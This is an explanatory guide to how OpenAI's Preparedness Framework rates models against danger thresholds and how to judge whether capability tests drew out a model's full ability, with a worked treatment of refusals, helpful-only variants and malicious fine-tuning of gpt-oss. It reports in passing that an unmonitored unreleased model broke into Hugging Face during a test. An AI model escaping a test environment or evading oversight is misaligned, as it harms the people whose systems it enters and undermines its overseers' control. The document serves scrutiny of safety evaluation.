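# How to judge whether OpenAI's tests drew out a model's full capability before it was rated below a danger threshold

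## What OpenAI's capability verdicts are and which ones are in force

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major AI model it releases. The card includes OpenAI's capability verdicts, which state whether the model is capable enough to help cause a catastrophe in any of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI has committed to putting protections in place before it releases a model rated above a threshold, or in the gravest cases before it develops the model further. These obligations don't apply to a model rated below the threshold, so wrongly rating a model below it exposes the public to more risk than wrongly rating one above it.

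The rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy dated 15 April 2025. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's other safety work covers lesser harms.

### Three categories and two thresholds

OpenAI issues verdicts only in what it calls Tracked Categories. A field qualifies if the AI capability has a plausible path to severe harm, tests can measure the capability, the harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and the damage would be immediate or beyond repair. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently qualify. Persuasion does not, and OpenAI now handles it under other policies. Nuclear and radiological weapons are among the separate Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without rating its models against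 the High and Critical thresholds.

OpenAI defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for each Tracked Category. A model reaches High when it would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical when it would open a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, real help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with 2021 tools. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, comparable to the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class of pathogens. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human help.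 OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the entire category, so a "biological and chemical" verdict is in practice a verdict on biology.

In cybersecurity, High means that the model removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Critical means either that the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no person guiding it, or that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

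A model is High in AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The sign could be either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its model o1 to its model o3 in about four weeks.

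Each rating has its own requirements. A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and security controls meant to keep adversaries away from the model itself. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls. At Critical, the requirements begin during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In April 2025 the company committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

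A verdict rates what the model could do without its safeguards, so OpenAI can sell a model it rates High if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The 2025 text also drops the earlier practice, which OpenAI now calls flawed, of rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model to see whether the danger had gone. A verdict of "below High" should therefore not depend on the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

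Older cards use a different scale. The first version of the framework, dated 18 December 2023, graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical (OpenAI, 2023). In April 2025 OpenAI dropped Low and Medium, saying they had played no operational part in its work, and kept High and Critical as thresholds.

### How OpenAI reaches a verdict

OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release. It also applies it to agents that significantly advance the state of the art, even if only its own staff use them, and to existing models whose terms of use change substantially, for example when customers are newly allowed to retrain them. Smaller models derived from one already rated below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a jump in capability. A verdict can therefore cover models that OpenAI never put through the full set of tests.

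Testing starts with automated evaluations. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each one in advance, which is a score it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. If the scores stayed under their indicative thresholds, it may also conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

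The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of OpenAI's board may review a decision, and the board may reverse it. Nobody outside the company has to agree, although OpenAI promises independent testing where it thinks a model warrants it and where such testing is "available and feasible".

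OpenAI reports its verdicts to the public in system cards. In its 2025 post *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. The framework itself commits OpenAI to disclose the scope of testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying the model, but lets it redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. Most outsiders can therefore check a verdict only against what OpenAI chooses to publish.

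### A test score is not a capability

The terms "capability threshold" and "indicative threshold" are easy to confuse in a system card. A capability threshold describes a real-world harm that the model could make possible, such as a novice using its help to make a known biological weapon. Testing this directly would require having a novice make such a weapon, so OpenAI uses proxy tests. An indicative threshold is a set score on one of those tests.

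One stand-in for High capability in biology is a set of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The mean score of 36 virologists who tried them was 22.1%. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its flagship model Astra scored 55.78%. The threshold is a convenient point of comparison with human experts. A model could pass it and still fail to guide a novice through real laboratory work, and a model that scored 29% might be dangerous as a tutor.

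OpenAI also uses judgement in applying its indicative thresholds. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests for High in biology and missed it on the fourth. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution, adding that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Setting the thresholds takes judgement too. For three of its four current tests for Critical in biology, OpenAI acknowledges that setting an indicative threshold is difficult and says it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

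### What elicitation means

Even if a test is a perfect stand-in for the dangerous capability and its threshold is well chosen, the score may not show the best the model can do. Suppose the owner of a young dog wants to know whether a garden fence a metre and a half high will keep it in. She puts up a board of that height and holds a biscuit on the far side, and the dog sits down. She learns very little from this, because the dog may have just eaten, it had no run-up, and the neighbour's cat, which is what it would really chase, wasn't there. If the dog had cleared the board, one jump would have shown that it could clear the fence.

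Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance in a test through better prompts, suitable tools, more computing time or additional training. The standard is what a determined attacker could get from the model, which is often more than an ordinary user would get. OpenAI adopts this aim in the framework but acknowledges that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on the model's capability.

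A below-threshold verdict therefore depends on elicitation much more than an above-threshold verdict does. It relies on the elicitation premise, which is the assumption that the tested performance comes close to the best the relevant attacker could obtain. If that assumption is wrong, the verdict may be wrong too. An above-threshold verdict can be wrong for other reasons, such as the model having seen the test problems during training, but better elicitation would only strengthen it.

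### Which text is in force

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traced the decision to two events. OpenAI had found that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. That estimate was not a published verdict, but it shows how underestimating a model can leave it without a safeguard.

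OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by the beginning of December 2026, so the April 2025 text is still the standard for judging a verdict. The Astra card, published in September after the announcement, supports this, since it defines the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in almost the same words as in 2025. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document does not replace the older policy, which OpenAI describes there as "the foundation" of its approach.

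The delay matters most at the Critical level. In the 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one, but the model came first. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still referred to "preliminary evidence". Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. In the meantime it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, which it then judged sufficient. Outsiders cannot check that judgement against the published framework, because it contains no standard for Critical safeguards.

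### The current verdicts

The table gives the ratings of OpenAI's latest models, with the below-threshold verdicts in bold. The ratings for GPT-5.6, a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and those for Astra come from its own card. The source for GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws, is a CNA news report.

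| Model and date of release | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (9 July 2026) | High, **below Critical** | High, **below Critical** | **Below High** |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | High, **below Critical** | Critical | **Below High** |
| GPT-6 Cyber (5 November 2026) | No rating reported | Critical | No rating reported |

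A rating of High is also a below-threshold verdict, because it implies that the model is not Critical. OpenAI sometimes says so explicitly, as it does for GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity and for Astra in biology. In the introduction to the GPT-5.6 card, it rates the models High in biology without saying that they are below Critical. Either way, the claim that the model is below Critical depends on the premise that the tests drew out its full capability, and a reader who takes "High" for the cautious answer will miss that. Only the cybersecurity ratings of Astra and GPT-6 Cyber avoid this problem, because there is no higher threshold.

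A verdict's date also matters, because OpenAI has committed to watching for better elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. A verdict from July describes what the testers could draw out of a model by July. Ratings can change between generations of a product line. CNA notes that GPT-6 Cyber's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated only High.

The table omits two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI covers them in an appendix that it added to the Astra card on 22 September, and their ratings may differ from Astra's. The next candidate for a verdict would be GPT-6.1 Astra, but on 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

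## Write the verdict out as an argument

OpenAI tends to deliver a below-threshold verdict in a single sentence. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, OpenAI writes that none of the three models reaches High in AI self-improvement. A sentence like that is the conclusion of an argument, and it is easier to judge with the rest of the argument on paper. The argument needs four premises:

1. The evaluations track the capability that the threshold describes.
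2. The scores come close to what the relevant adversary could extract from the model.
3. The scores fall short of the indicative thresholds.
4. The indicative thresholds sit at or before the point where the capability becomes dangerous.

If all four are true, the model is below the capability threshold. The second is the elicitation premise.

One of the biology tests in the same card shows how much of this OpenAI usually spells out. Gene therapists use a small, harmless virus called AAV to carry genes into cells, and some variants of its outer shell package their cargo better than others. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol 5,000 variants with measured results and asked it to predict how well 1,000 others would package their cargo. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. A simple baseline scored 0.288, Sol scored 0.529, and the indicative threshold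 was 0.600.

Comparing the two numbers shows that the score fell below the threshold. OpenAI is more cautious about whether the test tracks a dangerous capability, saying only that the skill "may be a proxy for some dual-use biological design capabilities". It also calls the threshold preliminary and bases it on expert advice. On elicitation, it says the model had a machine with a graphics processor, a Python environment and web search. It doesn't say whether a skilled person could have got a better result from the same model.

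OpenAI treats two other biology tests in the card similarly. It explains at some length how it chose the indicative thresholds, then reports in one line that Sol is below them. For one of the tests, in which the model predicts which proteins will bind to a target, OpenAI comes closer to stating the premise that it drew out the model's full capability. It says it gave the model a computer and a browser "to fully elicit its tool-use and reasoning capabilities". But that is OpenAI's aim, and it would be better evidence if a second team had tried hard to beat the score and failed.

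Checking the first and fourth premises requires looking at how OpenAI designed the tests. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience at Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks. They recommend that designers first settle which decision the test will inform, then the threat, then the capability that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and finally the level at which that capability becomes dangerous.

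They also describe a case where the first two premises are hard to satisfy together. Suppose a test asks a model to find a security flaw. If the model has internet access, it might look up a published description of the flaw, and the test would no longer measure the ability to discover new ones. Removing access prevents this, but then the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers are online. A precaution against cheating described in a card may therefore be sensible and still make the score a worse guide to what an attacker could do.

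### Why the conclusion fails without the elicitation premise

Suppose a specialist with better prompts and software could get Sol to score 0.62 on the virus test. The test could still track the right capability, the measured score would still be 0.529, and danger could still begin at 0.600, so all three premises could be true while the conclusion was false.

"Close to" in the elicitation premise can be made more exact. The verdict is right if the measured score *s* plus the elicitation gap *g* is less than the true danger point *d*, all on the test's own scale. Nobody knows *d*, but if the indicative threshold *t* is early enough, then *d* is at least *t*, so the verdict is right as long as *g* is smaller than *t* − *s*. On the virus test, *t* − *s* is 0.071.

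Sol beat its predecessor GPT-5.5 by only 0.001, but that doesn't make a gap of 0.071 generous. Both models were tested in the same conditions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure what better conditions would add. The near-tie may even be a warning, because when a newer model is stronger in other biology tests and ties on this one, one possible explanation is that the set-up is holding both models back.

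The GPT-5.6 card also describes a case where elicitation determines whether a model scores above or below a threshold. One biology test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people outside a field rarely have, and its indicative threshold is 80%. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65%, but it had declined to answer some questions fully. When OpenAI counted every such response as correct, the score rose to 83.8%.

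The best estimate is between the two figures, because GPT-5.4 would probably have got some of the questions it declined wrong if it had answered them. By rough arithmetic, it declined about eleven questions and would have needed to get nine of them right to reach 80%. OpenAI's generous scoring is the right choice for a verdict that a model is below a threshold, because any error it introduces makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

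### Why ruling a capability out is harder than showing it

If a model writes a working exploit once, it can write exploits, barring a flaw in the test. A hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt might have worked.

Nobody can try every prompt. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> possible 100-token prompts. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the ones that aren't. Attackers can also vary the tools they give the model, the number of attempts they make and how they split up a task.

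Anyone who concludes from failed tests that a model lacks a capability is assuming that the testers tried as hard as anyone will after release. This is almost never literally true, since a test team has a limited staff and a release date, while a popular model may have millions of users over many months. But testers can give themselves advantages that users won't have. They can work with a version that doesn't refuse, retrain the model a little for the task, or use far more computing time than an attacker could afford. If they still fail, it becomes reasonable to think that people without those advantages will fail too.

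Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reason similarly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They start from what they call a naive argument, that if the developer's own staff can't cause even a harmless stand-in for the harm, an outsider won't be able to cause the real thing. They then qualify it, because "a bad actor may put in much more effort than we do". When they test safeguards, they make up for this by giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or deliberately loosened defences. They also prefer testers who did not build the safeguards, so that testers and builders don't share blind spots.

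How much extra effort is enough is an open question. Shah and colleagues write that such tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

Failed tests can't prove that a model lacks a capability, but they can support a below-threshold verdict. Under the inequality above, testers only have to make it unlikely that the capability they missed is larger than the distance between the model's measured performance and the threshold, which doesn't require trying every possible prompt. For a very weak model, such as those of 2019, that distance is so large that almost any testing will do. Testing has to be more thorough as models approach a threshold, which is also when the verdict matters most.

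In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) pointed out that this was not yet a Critical rating. After gathering evidence for another 25 days, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. If the extra tests had all failed to show Critical capability, OpenAI would still have needed to argue that it had tried hard enough to draw that capability out before it could rate the model below Critical.

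Readers should look closely when OpenAI says it has ruled out a capability. In the GPT-5.6 card, it says this about Critical cybersecurity capability, after tests in which Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of the chosen software in standard configurations. It extends the conclusion to the smaller models Terra and Luna because they did worse on proxy tests. For all three models, the conclusion rests on a failed search, so its strength depends on how good the search was.

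### The standard OpenAI sets for itself

In section 3.1 of the framework, OpenAI says it intends its evaluations to show roughly everything that the relevant adversary could get out of the model it plans to release. It then lists four measures for doing this, and each gives the reader a question to ask about a card.

OpenAI commits to testing at the "highest-capability tier of system settings". The main setting is reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran capability tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". The phrase is misleading because the result is only the best score from the settings OpenAI sells, and an attacker with better prompts or software could exceed it. Maximum effort is also not always the best setting. When OpenAI tested whether models could improve a small AI model within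 five hours, they sometimes did worse at higher effort because they tailored their work too narrowly to the evaluation. OpenAI may also sell a stronger version than the one it tested. It tested GPT-5.5's Pro setting separately only where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. A reader therefore needs to know which settings OpenAI tried and whether the reported score is the best of them.

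Under the second clause, the tested version should have a negligible rate of safety refusals on these evaluations. OpenAI says this may require a separate variant of the model. The 2023 framework also promised tests on versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. The reader should ask which version OpenAI used for each test, how often it refused, and how OpenAI scored the refusals. In the GPT-5.4 example, the way refusals were scored could change the result by almost 19 percentage points.

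OpenAI also promises to use "the best presently-available scaffolds". A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The promise is vague about who the scaffolds must be available to, and on what date. OpenAI's engineers may have a better scaffold than any attacker, or a public one may have become better than theirs since the tests.

Some tests aren't designed to use the best scaffold. For a set of 72 machine-learning competition problems, OpenAI used a harness with extra computing time to produce strong solutions. It then ranked the solutions that models produced without that harness against the strong ones. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it doesn't measure any model's full capability. The relevant questions are who built the scaffold and whether anyone had a better one at the time.

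Lastly, OpenAI says that the effort should depend on the access an attacker is likely to have. Its example is that testers should fine-tune a model, or train it further on chosen examples, if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, can retrain it. Did the testers do at least as much with the model as customers will be able to do? In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that its results come from "an offline setting" unless it notes otherwise. A reader should find out whether that only means outside the live product or also without the internet.

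This fourth clause has a weakness when the verdict is below High. An attacker who stole the weights could fine-tune the model regardless of what OpenAI allows its customers to do. If OpenAI skips fine-tuning in its tests because the weights will stay private, the below-High verdict depends partly on keeping them secure. But the framework requires High-standard security controls only for models that OpenAI rates High, so the same verdict removes the requirement for stronger protection.

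Together, the four clauses make testers equal in most respects to a well-equipped attacker on the day of the test. Only the clause on refusals spares them work that many attackers would have to do, which is getting past the model's safety training. Even testers who meet the full standard will have little advantage over an attacker with more time and next year's scaffolds.

### Which adversary

The standard refers to "the adversary contemplated by our threat model", so how much elicitation is enough depends on the threshold. The table shows the adversary for each threshold, according to the framework's definitions, and what the tests would need to reflect.

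| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the tests need to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | A novice with basic technical training | Sustained help for someone who can't spot the model's mistakes |
| Biology, Critical | An expert, or the model itself with laboratory equipment | A specialist working with the model, and the model working alone |
| Cybersecurity, High | Attackers who want to run more operations | Automation, scale and cost |
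| Cybersecurity, Critical | Someone who supplies at most a broad goal | Long runs against hardened targets without human help |
| Self-improvement, High | OpenAI's own researchers | The model in the company's own working environment |
| Self-improvement, Critical | The model itself | Complete research projects without human help |

An expert can often draw more out of a model than a novice, because the expert knows what to ask and notices bad answers. A test that the model takes alone may understate what the model and an expert could do together. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that the nonprofit SecureBio found the model could substantially help some actors, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. A benchmark score from the model alone can't support or refute that conclusion, because it is about how much the model helps a particular kind of person.

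The novice is also a stronger adversary than the word suggests, because novices can use good prompts and scaffolds that more skilled people have put online. In the framework, OpenAI says it wants to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". For a novice, the high end includes everything that can be downloaded.

The standard fits self-improvement poorly, because the High threshold for it doesn't involve an outside attacker. It concerns how much the model helps OpenAI's staff, who have the company's code, large amounts of computing power and, presumably, more freedom to adapt the model than any customer. A fair test would measure how much those researchers could get from the model when they tried. OpenAI is best placed to find this out, and outsiders have little chance of checking it.

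### What the advisory group may conclude

Under Section 3.3 of the framework, if the automated evaluations stayed under their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group "may conclude that the model does not have High or Critical capability". The rule requires only the third premise, that the scores fell short, and the group does not have to find that the elicitation was adequate.

The group can still consider elicitation in its decision. The Capabilities Report must include any noteworthy observations that affect how to interpret the results, so staff could warn the group that a test was weak. OpenAI also says that deciding a model has crossed a threshold reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and lists the robustness of the test methods as an example of that evidence. But the group could follow section 3.3 fully without ever discussing elicitation,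 and there would then be nothing about it to report in the card.

The word "may" means the group doesn't have to conclude from low scores that a model is below a threshold, and can ask for deeper research instead. It also doesn't have to find that a model has crossed a threshold because its scores are high. Astra's precautionary High rating in biology shows how this discretion can favour caution.

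This sort of wording is common in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for significant decisions. They argue that this limits what outsiders can hold the companies to, but accept that it may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. Gekker and colleagues write that experts should argue about thresholds while designing the tests, so that everyone can agree afterwards on whether a result has crossed the threshold.

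If low scores automatically produced a below-threshold verdict, the group would have to ignore good reasons for distrusting the scores, and weak elicitation is one of the best. The group should therefore have discretion, provided that OpenAI publishes how the group used it. A reader should look in the card for evidence other than the scores and check whether it made the verdict more or less cautious. If there is none, the premise that the tests drew out the model's full capability has no explicit support, and the reader has to test it against the descriptions of the individual evaluations.

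## Check which version of the model was tested and whether it tried

OpenAI trains the models it sells to refuse dangerous requests, and many of its capability tests consist of such requests or harmless ones that resemble them. A score from the version customers get therefore depends on how willing the model is to help as well as on what it can do. An attacker who has found a way around the refusals gets everything the model can do. So before comparing a score with its indicative threshold, a reader should find out which version of the model was tested. It is also worth asking whether the model was trying its best, although that is much harder to establish.

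### How a refusal lowers a score

Most grading schemes don't distinguish a model that could have answered but didn't from one that couldn't. In the virology test, a response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so a refusal scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. OpenAI's models also give "safe completions", which offer some help but stop short of a full answer. These usually score zero too, and they are harder to spot because they look like answers from a model that doesn't know the details.

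Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report an extreme case in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They studied gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company was about to publish. On a test of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The version with its safety training intact scored 0% because it refused every question. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and gave it more practice in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

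GPT-5.4's scores of 65% and 83.8% for tacit, or practical, laboratory knowledge are less dramatic, but they fall on either side of the 80% threshold. Its score without refusals would depend on how well it did on the 18.8% of questions that it declined or only partly answered. OpenAI gives the lowest and highest figures in the table, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Assumption about the questions GPT-5.4 declined | Score | Against the 80% threshold |
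|---|---|---|
| It would have got them all wrong | 65% | Below |
| It would have guessed at random among the four options | About 70% | Below |
| It would have done as well as on the questions it answered | About 80% | Level |
| It would have got them all right | 83.8% | Above |

The most natural assumption is that GPT-5.4 would have done as well on the questions it declined as on the rest, which would put its score at 80.05% on a test where each question is worth 1.7 points. But it may have declined mostly easy questions or mostly hard ones, and outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't published the test. With these numbers, nobody could confidently say that the model's knowledge was below the threshold.

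Refusals can probably also affect tests made up of harmless questions, even though Wallace and colleagues saw many refusals on only one of their biology tests, the one about making threats. On a set of benign prompts about advanced biology, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 avoided needless refusals only 69.6% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that declines three in ten harmless biology prompts will probably decline some harmless test questions too. Its successor could then score higher on the same test by refusing less, and a reader comparing the raw scores would mistake this for a gain in skill.

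OpenAI's chart of the tacit-knowledge results is misleading in a similar way. It plots GPT-5.4's score without the adjustment for refusals, which makes the newer models look like a bigger advance than they are. OpenAI points this out in the text, but a reader who looks only at the chart will miss it.

### Helpful-only models, adjusted scores and fine-tuning

The most direct remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a variant that answers requests the released model would refuse. Wallace and colleagues made theirs by adding a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe prompts. Refusals of such prompts fell to nearly 0%, and with light adjustment of the training settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

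The GPQA check is important because clumsy retraining can make a model worse at everything. A damaged helpful-only model would understate the capability OpenAI built it to reveal, so a card should ideally report how both it and the original model scored on some harmless test. The helpful-only model may also come from an earlier snapshot than the released model. Wallace and colleagues worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss, and they warn that their numbers aren't exactly comparable with those in its model card. Removing refusals also doesn't restore knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology material out of gpt-oss's training data, so a helpful-only version might answer every question but provide little dangerous information.

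Counting refusals as successes takes much less work, because it only requires regrading the existing answers, not a new model. If the adjusted score is still below the threshold, refusals can't be the reason. But the method only works when refusals are fairly rare. gpt-oss refused every question about making biological threats, so the adjustment would have given it a useless estimate of 100%, five times the expert score. Long tasks are also a problem, because if a model works for six hours and then declines one step, the grader has no sensible way to decide whether it would have finished.

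The adjustment also raises a model's score when it refuses questions. Among the GPT-5.6 models, Terra had the highest adjusted score on the tacit-knowledge test, at 84.1%, although Sol scored highest on the other three laboratory tests. Terra may know more about that kind of laboratory work, it may have refused more questions, or the difference may be noise, and the adjusted score alone isn't enough to tell which. Raising scores for refusals doesn't weaken a below-threshold verdict, but it makes adjusted scores a poor way to rank models.

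Fine-tuning a model on examples of the dangerous task can bring out skills that removing its refusals wouldn't. The testers need suitable examples, people who know the field, and test questions kept out of the training so that the model can't just memorise the answers. A low score is still hard to interpret, since the model may have no further skill to bring out or the training may have been poor. A high score is ambiguous too, because the training may have taught the model something new. That matters only if an attacker couldn't do the same training, in which case the score overstates the danger.

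### Which version OpenAI tested

OpenAI says at the start of the GPT-5.6 card's capability section that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It doesn't say it used a helpful-only model or fine-tuning, and it says fine-tuning might draw out more capability than its tests did. On a literal reading, OpenAI tested its ordinary models and adjusted one biology score for refusals.

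That reading is probably incomplete, because versions of Sol with fewer refusals existed. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI mentions testing Sol internally on a cybersecurity benchmark "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", and SecureBio tested a "railfree" variant for the GPT-5.6 card. But a reader can't tell from the general statement which of OpenAI's own scores came from such versions. This matters most for the three biology tests behind the verdict that Sol is below Critical, because OpenAI's descriptions of them give neither the version tested nor a refusal rate.

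Wallace and colleagues report this better in the gpt-oss study, where they briefly explain which version they tested, how often it refused and why they thought that was good enough. For biology, they compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, as a stand-in for what someone could get from o3 by tricking it past its refusals or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

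The reason for using the ordinary model in cybersecurity tests may not carry over to newer models. OpenAI's current policy restricts long-running vulnerability research by AI agents, which its hardest cybersecurity test requires. Its models have also become better at following the policy. On OpenAI's check against real user traffic, Sol scored 0.981, compared with 0.928 for GPT-5.5. An older model's refusal rate therefore doesn't show how often Sol would refuse on such a test. The choice of version can make a difference to the results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described growing evidence that leading companies' models can plan and carry out attacks, especially with their safeguards lowered.

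### The promise to fine-tune

OpenAI once promised to do more than remove refusals. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing ordinary models with carefully tailored prompts, and also versions without safeguards that it had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, because fine-tuning might draw out capabilities better.

OpenAI's 2025 framework still requires a version of the model that rarely refuses, but it now mentions fine-tuning for misuse only as an example of what testers should do if the company is going to release the weights. Within a day or so of the update, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). He also wrote that he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that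 the work "wasn't strictly required".

Adler was right that OpenAI's commitment had shrunk, but the change is narrower than that summary suggests. OpenAI still has to test a model that rarely refuses, and making one usually involves fine-tuning. But it dropped the general promise to train a model for each dangerous task and then test how good it becomes.

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it was releasing models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up, with deeper checks from time to time. It gave no reason for dropping this promise in particular. Around then, the company faced reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", as The Decoder reported. He was answering a complaint about time, not Adler's complaint, but the two are hard to separate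 in practice because fine-tuning a model for several kinds of misuse takes time and skilled people.

A fair argument for the narrower rule is that customers who reach a model only through OpenAI's servers can't fine-tune it unless the company lets them. Testing a fine-tuned version would then exaggerate the risk, and OpenAI might put heavy safeguards on models that don't need them. The argument against the rule is that someone might steal the weights, and that fine-tuning is one of the few ways testers can make up for having less time than attackers.

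How much the change matters depends on how much capability fine-tuning adds once the refusals are gone. If it adds only a point or two, OpenAI gave up little, but if it adds twenty, a below-threshold rating made without fine-tuning is much less reliable than it appears.

### What malicious fine-tuning added to gpt-oss

OpenAI has published one detailed attempt to find out. It could not take gpt-oss back after releasing the weights, so its own rule called for fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues tried to do the worst a capable attacker could do, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. They used the same training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning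 models and ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning effort.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to use a web browser while answering public and internal questions and finding deliberate errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained the same model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a system or a file to retrieve a hidden string. They kept professional-level challenges out of the training and used them for the final test.

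They then compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher |
| OpenAI's three other biology tests | Lower |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio | About the same on average |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower |
| Simulated attacks on small networks | Both 0% without hints |

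Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, rather than from the specialist training. Wallace and colleagues aimed some of that training at finding errors in protocols, because gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts there in early experiments. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts.

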